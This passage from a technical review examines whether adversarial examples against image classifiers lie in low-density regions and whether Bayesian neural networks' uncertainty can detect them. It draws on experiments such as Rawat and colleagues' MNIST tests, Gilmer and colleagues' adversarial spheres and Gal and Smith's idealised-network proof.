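x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ [−log p̄(y | x)])

Averaging the gradients of the hundred separate losses instead would give the most weight to networks that the attack has already fooled. Suppose there are two classes and two sampled networks. Network A gives the true label a probability p of 0.9, and network B, which the attack has already fooled, gives it 0.1. The gradient of −log p with respect to a network's score for the true label has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Plain averaging therefore gives B nine times as much weight as A. In the loss of the averaged prediction, each network's gradient is also multiplied by its p, so both have size 0.09. By this standard, Rawat and colleagues chose the better white-box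 attack, though it takes only one step.

Rawat and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, in which they altered images to fool an ordinary convolutional network and then showed them to the BNNs. This simulates an attacker who cannot see the BNN, but the attack can be very weak. For example, Bradshaw and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest changes that fooled an ordinary MNIST network. Their Gaussian process hybrid misclassified only 0.9% of the resulting images, barely more than its 0.7% error rate on clean digits.

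Rawat and colleagues measured uncertainty in three ways: predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio. The last is one minus the probability of the likeliest label:

variation ratio = 1 − max_c p̄(c | x)

A closely related version of the ratio is the share of sampled networks whose predicted label differs from the most common one. With ten classes, both versions range from 0 to 0.9, because the most common label always has at least a tenth of the total.

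The variation ratio does not depend on how probability is distributed among the less likely digits. If the most likely digit has a probability of 0.6, the ratio is 0.4 whether the rest goes to one other digit or is spread evenly over all nine. Predictive entropy is 0.97 bits in the first case and 2.24 bits in the second. Like predictive entropy, the variation ratio of the averaged prediction cannot distinguish ambiguity from disagreement.

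### Accuracy falls and uncertainty rises

The BNNs' accuracy collapsed as ε grew, and averaging over a hundred networks did not prevent this. But all three measures of uncertainty rose along with the errors, so Rawat and colleagues concluded that BNNs "can be considered for detecting adversarial examples".

The rise in mutual information is the most important result here, because it means that the sampled networks disagreed, so one step of FGSM did not drive them all into the same confident mistake. The pattern appeared with four quite different approximations, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training method. The study shows that, for MNIST digits and this attack, a BNN's errors tend to come with higher uncertainty.

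The evidence on dropout is more mixed, even on MNIST. In Louizos and Welling's test, dropout stayed more accurate than the other Bayesian methods, but its entropy stayed low, and on average it gave its preferred label a probability above 0.7. In a similar FGSM test in *Bayesian Hypernetworks* (2017), where one network is trained to generate the weights of another, mutual information rose strongly for the hypernetworks but not for dropout. The attack took its gradient from a single sampled network. When the researchers used 32 samples instead, accuracy fell further at the same ε, but the adversarial images could be easier to detect with an informative measure of uncertainty.

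Rawat and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the digits, and the networks' uncertainty changed much as it did under attack. A threshold on uncertainty, like one on density, therefore can't be used to distinguish harmless noise from tampering.

The network trained with probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident about some images of pure noise, which are at least as unlike MNIST as any adversarial image. Its higher uncertainty on adversarial digits therefore did not come from a general tendency to be uncertain about inputs unlike the training data.

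### From uncertainty to distance from the data

Rawat and colleagues nevertheless explained their main result by arguing that a BNN is uncertain about adversarial images, as it is about noisy ones, because both are far from the data. As evidence, they measured how far images were from their nearest neighbours in pixel space. That distance is not a measure of density, and in this experiment it mostly reflects how much the experimenters chose to change the images.

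One of their comparisons is between FGSM at ε = 0.5 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If FGSM changes each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.5, the image moves a straight-line distance of 0.5 × √784 = 14. The noise moves it about as far. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 shortens both distances. Suppose the nearest training image was originally 6 away. Random noise adds about 14² to the squared distance, so the new distance is about √(6² + 14²), or 15.2. Almost any change this large would move the image far from its neighbours, whether or not it fooled a classifier. Shifting a digit sideways by two pixels can also change the pixel distance a lot, even though the result is still an ordinary digit.

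Another problem with ε = 0.5 is that an attacker could turn any digit into the same blank grey square, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. If the attack makes a digit unreadable, the network should be highly uncertain. The rise in uncertainty at smaller ε doesn't have this problem.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) described a mechanism that could produce similar uncertainty under attack and under noise. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black (zero). In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights on those pixels are multiplied by zero throughout training, so they don't affect the fit to the data and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a test image has grey corners, each sampled network multiplies the grey by a different random weight, and their predictions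 differ.

It follows that the direction of the change hardly matters for these pixels. Let the prior on each such weight have mean zero and variance s², and let pixel i change by δᵢ. Across sampled networks, the input to a hidden unit then varies by an additional

s² · Σᵢ δᵢ²

The scatter depends on the changes only through their squares. For freshly drawn networks, an attack that moves each pixel by ε therefore causes as much scatter here as Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε, even though the attack is optimised and the noise is random. The resulting uncertainty does reflect something unusual about the input, but it is a response to grey in the corners, and the attack may affect the label through different pixels.

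This can be only part of the explanation for the four networks. Bayes by Backprop penalises departures from the prior, so weights that the data don't constrain should stay close to it. Dropout networks usually train with a penalty on large weights, which pushes unconstrained weights towards zero, and dropout then barely changes them. Izmailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with HMC and explained why many approximations that take less computation avoid it. They also found that it causes errors even without an attacker. On MNIST digits with added brightness or fog, a convolutional BNN with one choice of prior did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

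Better inference would not make uncertainty a reliable measure of distance from the data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact Bayesian inference for some regression problems. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect the data density p(x), and networks of ordinary width sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave consistent results. They illustrate the reason with a model that allows only two functions, which give different answers everywhere. Once the data rule out one function, the model has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, however far from the data.

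### One gradient step on simple images

FGSM tries to raise the loss −log p̄(y | x), which depends only on the probability of the true label. A prediction spread evenly over ten digits gives the true label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3 nats. A confident error that gives it a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats. An attack that recomputes the gradient can pass through the even prediction on its way to the confident error. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it may stop where the network is still uncertain.

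Bradshaw and colleagues gave a geometric version of this argument for their Gaussian process hybrid. Each class occupies a region of high confidence surrounded by uncertain space, so one step may move an image out of its own region without reaching another. On MNIST, the one-step FGSM attack did much less damage to the hybrid than to an ordinary network, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which takes many steps, made the hybrid misclassify 619 of 1,000 digits. The researchers used the attack's default settings and warned that tuning might make it more effective.

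Li and Gal had also tried a many-step attack, and their result favours the uncertainty hypothesis. They altered digits in up to 40 steps of 0.01 each to get them labelled as zeros. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain at the end, and where they did become confident, the image looked like a zero. But the total change could reach 0.4 per pixel, enough to redraw the digit. Li and Gal noted that other attacks keep the change as small as possible and so stay near the data manifold, where there would be less reason to expect uncertainty to rise. Feng and colleagues later obtained much less favourable results for BNNs under many-step attacks.

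None of the attacks in Rawat and colleagues' study was designed to keep uncertainty low, although uncertainty was the proposed means of detecting them. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a defence only against attacks not adapted to it is "of very limited utility". *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) pointed out that several of these early papers had used only simple fast-gradient attacks, and reported images that BNNs misclassified without unusual uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks that directly raise or lower the uncertainty of variational BNNs, measured as predictive entropy, though lowering it proved harder.

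MNIST also makes altered images unusually easy to spot. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack with ε = 0.3 fills the black background with greys that rarely occur in the training data. Rounding every pixel to black or white gave an ordinary network about as much robustness as adversarial training had achieved on MNIST. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so a pixel whose brightness changes slightly still has a common value.

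In earlier tests on photographs, Bradshaw and colleagues found that very small changes to CIFAR-10 images fooled both their hybrid and an ordinary network, although the hybrid held up somewhat better. On MNIST, the single-step FGSM attack had produced almost maximal entropy in Louizos and Welling's best network. When they repeated the experiment on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, every method they tried was overconfident, including dropout and the independent normal distributions of Bayes by Backprop, two of the four approximations that Rawat and colleagues tested. Louizos and Welling suspected that the larger number of pixel values made adversarial examples harder to escape.

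## Two concentric spheres: adversarial examples where data are dense

The experiments on images had to rely on estimates of the density p(x) or on distances between pixels. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) instead created a dataset whose density they could write down exactly, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The paper first appeared as *Adversarial Spheres*, and the dataset is still called that.

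The data are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the origin. The task is to tell which sphere a point comes from, which depends only on its distance from the origin. The points are spread uniformly over each sphere, so the density is the same everywhere on a given sphere, and there are no data off the two spheres.

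Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points. It then classified 20 million new points without a single error. To look for errors among the data, they changed the projection step of PGD. If v is the position after a gradient step from a starting point x, the attack rescales v to the length of x:

xₜ₊₁ = ‖x‖ · v / ‖v‖

The search therefore stays on the sphere, so the true class cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it reached a misclassified point after an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

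These errors show that not all adversarial examples have low density. Each one has the same density as the correctly classified point it started from, so even a detector that knew p(x) exactly could not use it to tell the two apart. A two-sided typicality rule fails too, because every point on the sphere is equally typical. The experiment does not test the weaker claim that most attacks end where data are sparse, because this attack was restricted to the sphere.

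A simpler network helps to explain how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is flawless if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but well over half of its coefficients were outside this range. A typical point on the inner sphere spreads its squared length over all 500 directions, so the sum comes out close to the average coefficient and the individual mistakes cancel. A point that lies entirely along one direction with αᵢ = 1.1 gets a sum of 1.1 and the wrong label, but random sampling practically never produces such a point.

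With 50 million training points, this simpler network reached a perfect solution. But when Gilmer and colleagues started from perfect coefficients, training lowered the average loss and pushed some coefficients out of range. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and errors that random sampling never finds hardly affect it.

### How a rare error comes close to every point

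Suppose a network misclassifies one millionth of the inner sphere. A classical theorem of geometry implies that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. If the cap is centred on the first axis, it consists of all points whose first coordinate x₁ is greater than some number b.

The 500 squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each averages 1/500. The coordinate x₁ is therefore close to normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 4.75 standard deviations once in a million draws, which puts the edge of the cap at

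b ≈ 4.75 / √500 ≈ 0.21

A typical point has x₁ close to zero and is about 0.21 from the cap. Two random points are much farther apart, at about √2, or 1.41, because their squared distance is 2 − 2x·y and x·y is close to zero in high dimensions.

In three dimensions, a cap covering one millionth of the sphere has a radius of 0.002, and a typical point is about 1.4 away from it. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies in a narrow band around the equator, whichever point is the pole. A cap that contains even a millionth of the surface must extend almost to that band.

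For any error rate μ and dimension n, the greatest possible average distance to an error is roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At an error rate of one in ten million, this distance is 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and the average distance was always close to the greatest possible for the network's error rate. More robustness therefore requires far fewer errors. For an average distance of 0.5, a network would have to misclassify less than one point in 10²⁸.

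*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) showed that the near-constant distance between random points is enough to build such a classifier. Points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 from one another and points on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a new point with many neighbours at a distance of about 1.41 belongs to the inner sphere. This rule is almost perfectly accurate even under attack.

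Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial errors on the spheres are not a special kind of error and bear no mark of tampering. They did not extend the bound to images. On MNIST, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits and whose average straight-line distance from a digit is 6.59. The nearest errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were 1.3 away. The geometry of digits therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice.

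### Conditions that make adversarial examples unavoidable

The cap argument needs a classifier that already makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar result that also covers classifiers with none. Suppose that the density of a class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, and that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the sphere. A random point of the class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε, measured along the surface, of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

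1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 500, ε = 0.2 and a class that covers the sphere evenly (V = 1), this probability is 99.997%. If the class is so concentrated that V = 100,000, the formula gives a negative number, which provides no guarantee.

The theorem covers any change of label, even where the true class changes too. If two classes each fill half of the sphere, almost every point lies near the border between them. A flawless classifier changes its label at that border, but the points across it are not adversarial examples because their true class is different.

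The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every input. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the bound may not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could still push ordinary inputs into the rejected region. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a detector based on density or uncertainty.

The researchers proved a version for images, on the cube of all possible pixel values. If images filled this cube evenly, more than 99% of them would be misclassified or within a straight-line distance of 1 from an image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, that distance is a typical change of less than 0.02 per pixel value. But real images are far from evenly distributed, and the guarantee weakens as a class becomes more concentrated. When the researchers enlarged MNIST digits to have about as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were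 still much easier to attack. They attributed the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Concentration is necessary for robustness. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class keeps nearly all its probability within a volume that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Concentration is not sufficient, because two classes might concentrate in the same place. In their example of a robust case, one class lies around a point P on the sphere, at distances uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut separates the two. A change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across the cut, and almost none of the second. The density of the first class has no upper limit near P, so the bound of Shafahi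 and colleagues does not apply.

Real images appear to be concentrated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, fitted a box around each class in three image datasets (seeds, food and AI-generated images) and measured its volume at several resolutions. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. For volumes this small, the cube theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist at the size of change that real attacks need. Yet the attacks became easier as resolution increased. The researchers leave open whether the data or the network architecture is the cause.

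### Bayesian inference on the spheres

On a sphere the density is constant, so if a model is more uncertain about adversarial points than about ordinary ones, the reason cannot be their density. Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether it is. They did not use a full BNN but Bayesian logistic regression on the squared coordinates:

p(y = 1 | x, w) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ²)

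Here σ turns any number into a probability. The model resembles a network that is Bayesian only in its last layer, and its posterior is easier to sample accurately than a whole network's. Bekasov and Murray trained it on just 1,000 points in 500 dimensions.

The attack searches the whole sphere, with no perturbation limit, for the point where the averaged probability of the wrong class is highest. With only two classes, a more confident error always has a lower predictive entropy, so the attack is already adaptive against a detector that uses entropy.

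| Method | Average probability of the true class, ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class found by the attack | The same adversarial points, newly drawn models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best set of weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
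| Variational, hierarchical | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| Monte Carlo, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The model with a single set of weights was almost certain of the wrong class at its worst point. For the Monte Carlo version, Bekasov and Murray used slice sampling, which, like HMC, converges to the exact posterior as the number of samples grows. The attack still made this version choose the wrong class, but it gave that class a probability of only 0.558 (a predictive entropy of 0.99 bits). A second set of 1,000 samples gave the same point the correct label, so the attack had partly exploited the particular samples it was run against.

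The bootstrap ensemble did much worse. It trains each model on a random resample of the training data, and practitioners often treat it as a substitute for Bayesian inference. Its models made the same mistakes as each other, and a newly trained ensemble repeated them with almost the same confidence.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution fitted at its peak. Its uncertainty was high on adversarial points but equally high on ordinary ones, so it cannot be used to detect adversarial points. Many steep boundaries fit the data equally well, so the posterior is nearly flat around its peak and the fitted distribution was far too wide.

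Variational inference gave results close to those of Monte Carlo, even though its distribution left out the large weights typical of the true posterior. A hierarchical version matched the posterior better but allowed a more confident error. In this experiment, a better approximation to the posterior did not make adversarial points easier to detect.

The prior mattered more. All directions on a sphere are equivalent, so the correct weights must be nearly equal. The last model in the table uses a prior that draws the weights around a shared, unknown mean. It made confident predictions on ordinary points, and the attack found no misclassified points. Gal and Smith extend this idea by proving that an idealised model with the full symmetry built in makes no errors on the sphere.

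A Bayesian model with an accurately sampled posterior was uncertain about adversarial points that had the same density, p(x), as all the others. Its uncertainty came from having only 1,000 training points and a prior that did not include the spheres' symmetry, not from differences in density.

The attack may have been too weak to find the worst errors. Against the sampled models, Bekasov and Murray reduced the step size to a hundredth of its usual value because the optimisation was unstable, and they stopped after ten steps without noticeable improvement. An attack that ran longer, or that optimised against many more samples, might find more confident errors that carry over to new samples.

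### On and off the manifold of images

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built an image dataset with a known manifold to test whether attacks on images also stay among the data. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and the manifold is the set of images it can produce.

They first ran ordinary PGD with ε = 0.3 and looked for the image on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. The closest image was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly off the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the 50-dimensional space through its nearest neighbours.

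This supports the claim that most adversarial examples from ordinary attacks lie off the manifold, but random noise would give a similar result. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random change has on average only 50/784, or 6%, of its squared length within a given 50-dimensional space, so the part of the change that points off the manifold is about 97% as long as the whole change. Almost any attack that ignores the manifold will therefore leave it.

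Stutz and colleagues then confined the attack to the manifold. Their program, or a generative network in the case of real images, acts as a decoder that turns a short code z into an image. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

Here f is the classifier. For the synthetic letters, this means looking for a shift, rotation or other transformation that causes an error. The attack found misclassified images on all the datasets, which included clothing and faces, but these images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also usually required larger pixel changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, so many may fall outside the standard ε.

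More training data lowered the success rate of the on-manifold attack along with the ordinary test error, but had little effect on the success rate of PGD. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. The errors on the spheres fit this description, since the simpler network made none once it had enough training points.

On CIFAR-10, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) compared PGD restricted to an approximate manifold with PGD restricted to directions away from it. The off-manifold attack needed much smaller changes than the on-manifold attack, and only slightly larger ones than unrestricted PGD. The on-manifold attack produced visible features of the new class, such as bird features in a picture of a plane. An attacker who stays on the manifold to evade a density detector therefore has to change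 the image more, and risks changing what it shows. But according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable to on-manifold attacks because it concentrates on off-manifold directions.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric reason why off-manifold errors are so close. The researchers started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned at least 90% probability to a chosen class, such as "cat". The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real images of a class. Because every search began with static, this mostly means that nearly any static image has a "cat" nearby. Across 18 networks, those for which such images varied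 in fewer dimensions were more robust. But in the paper's simplified model, even a region of full dimension is about 7 away from a random point, while a CIFAR-10 attack with ε = 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.7. Dimension alone therefore does not explain how close real errors are.

Standard attacks still leave the manifold in newer systems. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on models that link images and text push the models' internal representations away from those of clean images, and it uses that distance to detect them. Staying close to the manifold can help an attack work on other networks, as well as evade detectors. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), off-manifold changes tend to exploit quirks of the network used to build the attack and so fail on others. Its method repeatedly pulls the altered image back towards a learned manifold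 while keeping the change within the perturbation limit.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched a learned manifold without starting from a real image. They used BigGAN, a network that generates photographs from a list of numbers, and looked for inputs that produced images two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers labeled differently. For example, one classifier assigned high confidence to "lion" and the other to "container ship". They made 1,008 such images using pairs drawn from four classifiers and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

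The choices of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each classifier matched people only about half the time. The average across classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched the person's choice. More informatively, none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others, and the search succeeded for every pair of classifiers and every combination of the eight classes tested. Adversarial training had therefore not removed errors on the images that BigGAN can generate. These images often mix features of two classes and do not always look natural, so some may still be improbable as photographs.

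## Gal and Smith: when low density and high uncertainty coincide

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had detected many adversarial digits by rejecting low-density inputs, but Gilmer and colleagues had found adversarial points on spheres of uniform density. In 2018 Gal and Smith tried to explain how both results could be true. They argued that if a classifier has the right symmetries built in, its adversarial examples can lie only where data are sparse. A Bayesian network with these symmetries would be uncertain there, so it could decline to classify those inputs. They proved that an idealised network of this kind has no adversarial examples, then tested parts of the argument on images whose density they could calculate.

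### Two conditions for an idealised network

Gal and Smith define an adversarial example more broadly than usual by including "garbage" images, which look nothing like the training data but which the network still classifies with high probability. Their definition is also narrower than usual, because an altered input x + η counts only if the network confidently puts x in one class and x + η in another. With two classes, "confidently" means with a probability above 1 − τ, where τ is a small number such as 0.1. If a network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.6 for an altered digit, it has made an error, but the digit is not an adversarial example under this definition.

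The theorem has two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The network gives the correct label, with probability 1, to every training example and to every transformed version of it that has the same label in the data. If a digit shifted sideways is still the same digit, the network's output must stay the same too.
- **Uncertainty.** Each of these points has a ball around it in which the network is confident. Outside all the balls, the mutual information is greater than H(τ), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities τ and 1 − τ. For τ = 0.1 this is 0.47 bits, almost half the maximum of 1 bit.

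The training examples and their transformed versions together form the augmented training set. The network never trains on the transformed versions, which appear only in the proof to represent what the architecture guarantees. On the two spheres, for example, a rotation never changes the class, so a rotation-invariant network that has learned one point from each sphere classifies both spheres correctly.

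Gal and Smith argue that Gilmer and colleagues' network could make errors on the spheres, where the data are dense, because it had no built-in rotation invariance. With that invariance, any remaining confident errors must lie off the spheres, where there are no data. Gal and Smith suggest that Li's success with density on MNIST also depended on some additional condition of this kind, but they did not test Li's model.

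### The proof step by step

The proof is for two classes and assumes that no training input belongs to both. Let p(x) be the BNN's averaged probability of class 1.

1. At a training point of class 1, every sampled network outputs 1, so p = 1.
2. The output changes continuously with the input, so p stays above 1 − τ within some distance δ of that point. This gives the ball. Around a point of class 0, p stays below τ in the same way.
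3. At any input outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds H(τ) by the uncertainty condition.
4. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it exceeds H(τ) too. This is possible only if p lies between τ and 1 − τ. The network is therefore not confident, and the input is not adversarial.
5. An input inside a ball gets the same label as the training point at the centre, which the proof takes to be correct. Every input is either inside a ball or outside them all, so there are no adversarial examples.

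With τ = 0.1, for example, a mutual information of 0.5 bits forces p to lie between 0.11 and 0.89.

### How much the conditions assume

Gal and Smith prove that if such a network exists, it has no adversarial examples. They point out that they do not prove one exists, and they leave it as an empirical question whether real BNNs come close.

No network can meet the uncertainty condition as stated. Inside a ball around a point of class 1, p is above 1 − τ, so by continuity it is at least 1 − τ on the surface, and the predictive entropy there is at most H(τ). But any part of the surface that no other ball covers counts as outside, where the mutual information has to be greater than H(τ). This is a contradiction, because mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. The condition is easy to repair, since the proof only needs the predictive entropy to be at least H(τ) outside the balls.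 But the repaired condition amounts to assuming that the network is never confident outside the balls, which is most of what the theorem concludes.

The invariance condition is also a strong assumption. Gal and Smith have in mind transformations such as shifts and small deformations, but their definition allows any transformation that preserves the labels of the training examples, including one that turns a photograph of a cat into any other photograph of a cat. The augmented training set then contains every unambiguous image of a cat, and the network must label them all correctly with certainty. The condition therefore assumes that the network makes no errors on the data manifold. If fewer transformations were allowed, the ball around a training example might contain a new input of the other class, which the network would confidently mislabel.

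Nor does the right symmetry make a network uncertain away from the data. Suppose that every network in the posterior on the spheres depends only on the distance r from the origin, and gives the outer sphere the probability

σ(a(r − 1.15)), with a ≥ 20

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. All these networks are perfectly rotation-invariant, and they label both spheres correctly with a probability of at least 95%. At r = 2, where there are no data, each gives the outer sphere a probability above 0.9999999. The mutual information is practically zero there, so the posterior fails the uncertainty condition.

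D'Angelo and Henning argue that the two requirements can conflict. In their example, the data come from a periodic function on a limited interval. A Gaussian process whose prior allows only periodic functions had a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out points, compared with 0.029 for one whose prior is based on the distance between inputs. But the periodic model's uncertainty did not rise outside the interval, because its prior fixed how the function continues. Built-in knowledge improves predictions by excluding functions, but these are often the functions whose different predictions away from the data would have raised the uncertainty there.

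The distance-based prior does make uncertainty follow density. For a Gaussian process, the variance at a new input x has the form

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where k measures how strongly the prior links the outputs at two inputs, the xᵢ are the training inputs and the weights βᵢ depend on x and the data. With a distance-based k, the first term is constant and the sum is large where there are many training inputs nearby. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the uncertainty roughly as a constant minus the density. For infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, the most common type, the first term varies and k does not behave like a measure of distance, so the argument fails. It works for networks with cosine units, and Gal and Smith likewise name a network with sine units as one whose uncertainty rises away from the data. However, the sum is likely to be a poor estimate of density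 in high dimensions, which is where images lie.

### Robustness and coverage

A classifier can avoid all adversarial examples by rejecting every input that is not identical to a training example. It would be perfectly robust, but useless. The share of valid inputs that a classifier accepts is its coverage, and the purpose of the invariance condition is to keep it high. Gal and Smith compare several idealised models trained on a finite number of points from the spheres:

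| Idealised model | Adversarial examples on the spheres | Confident predictions far from the data | Ordinary points accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | All |
| Ordinary network, rotation-invariant | None | Possible | All |
| BNN | None | None | Hardly any |
| BNN, rotation-invariant | None | None | All |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance limit | None | None | Hardly any |

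The BNN without rotation invariance has such low coverage because its balls are tiny compared with the sphere. Suppose each ball has a radius of 0.3, the gap between the two spheres. In 500 dimensions, a ball centred on a point of the inner sphere covers less than one part in 10²⁶⁰ of that sphere's surface. Even 50 million training points would leave almost all of the sphere uncovered, so the network would reject almost every new point.

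Real Bayesian models behave differently. Bekasov and Murray's Monte Carlo model did not meet the uncertainty condition, because it was confident about ordinary points far outside any such balls even though it had no built-in rotation invariance.

Gal and Smith object to the seemingly simpler option of giving an ordinary rotation-invariant network a third class, "don't know", because every radius other than 1 and 1.3 would belong to this class and the training set would need infinitely many examples. They also consider a limit on the distance to the nearest training point, but how much a given distance matters depends on how dense the data are in that region.

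Nobody has a complete list of the transformations that preserve a photograph's class, so Gal and Smith use test accuracy as evidence of invariance. If no input is ambiguous and a classifier's error rate is exactly zero, it must give an image and its transformed version the same label, except on a set of probability zero. They cite accuracy above 99% on MNIST as a sign that real networks come close. But the theorem requires the correct label at every point, and on the spheres even very rare errors lay near typical points.

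### Images of known density

To test the link between density and uncertainty, Gal and Smith needed images whose density they could calculate. They built a dataset called Manifold MNIST from a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder like those in deep Bayes. The encoder turned each digit image into two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a plane. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4 and placed a small Gaussian on each point. The sum of these Gaussians gave an exact density over the plane. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into training images.

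An image's density also depends on how likely the decoder is to produce the image from each code, so Gal and Smith estimated the density by importance sampling, as Li and colleagues had done. On test images, the estimate correlated strongly with the exact density on the plane.

Gal and Smith first attacked an ordinary convolutional network, using the fast gradient method in several steps. The density fell on average as the images became adversarial, though the digits still looked much like the originals. This agrees with Song and colleagues' result on photographs, without the worry that the density model might be wrong. However, the decoded images form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost any change that ignores this surface, including random noise, will move an image off it and lower the density.

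They then sampled a BNN with HMC, the most accurate sampling method available, and measured its mutual information on an evenly spaced grid of codes. Mutual information was low in dense regions and high in sparse ones, with a strong correlation overall. This is direct evidence that a BNN's uncertainty can follow density. But every image on the grid was decoded from a code, so they showed the correlation only on the two-dimensional surface of decoded images. Most of an adversarial change points away from this surface, and Gal and Smith did not compare uncertainty with density there.

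Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, found a similar relationship on even simpler images. Each image had four pixels, drawn independently from a distribution that favours mid-grey, so its density was the product of the four pixels' known densities. They trained a BNN by variational inference on 5,000 images to predict a weighted sum of the pixels, and measured epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the sampled predictions. On average, this uncertainty was higher where the density was lower.

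The result might instead reflect distance from the average input. In Bayesian linear regression, uncertainty about the weights makes predictions spread least at the average input, and more the further an input is from it. The average image here is mid-grey, which is also the most probable. If mid-grey pixels had been rare and dark and light ones common, the average would have been the same, and a linear model would still have been most certain at mid-grey. The test therefore can't distinguish a network whose uncertainty follows density from one that is less certain further from the average. Ancell and colleagues did not attack the network.

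### An attack that draws a new network at each step

Gal and Smith also attacked the HMC network on Manifold MNIST with the momentum iterative method (MIM), which had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. Like PGD, MIM takes repeated gradient steps within the limit ε, but each step also keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

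| Network | ε | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy under attack | Average entropy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

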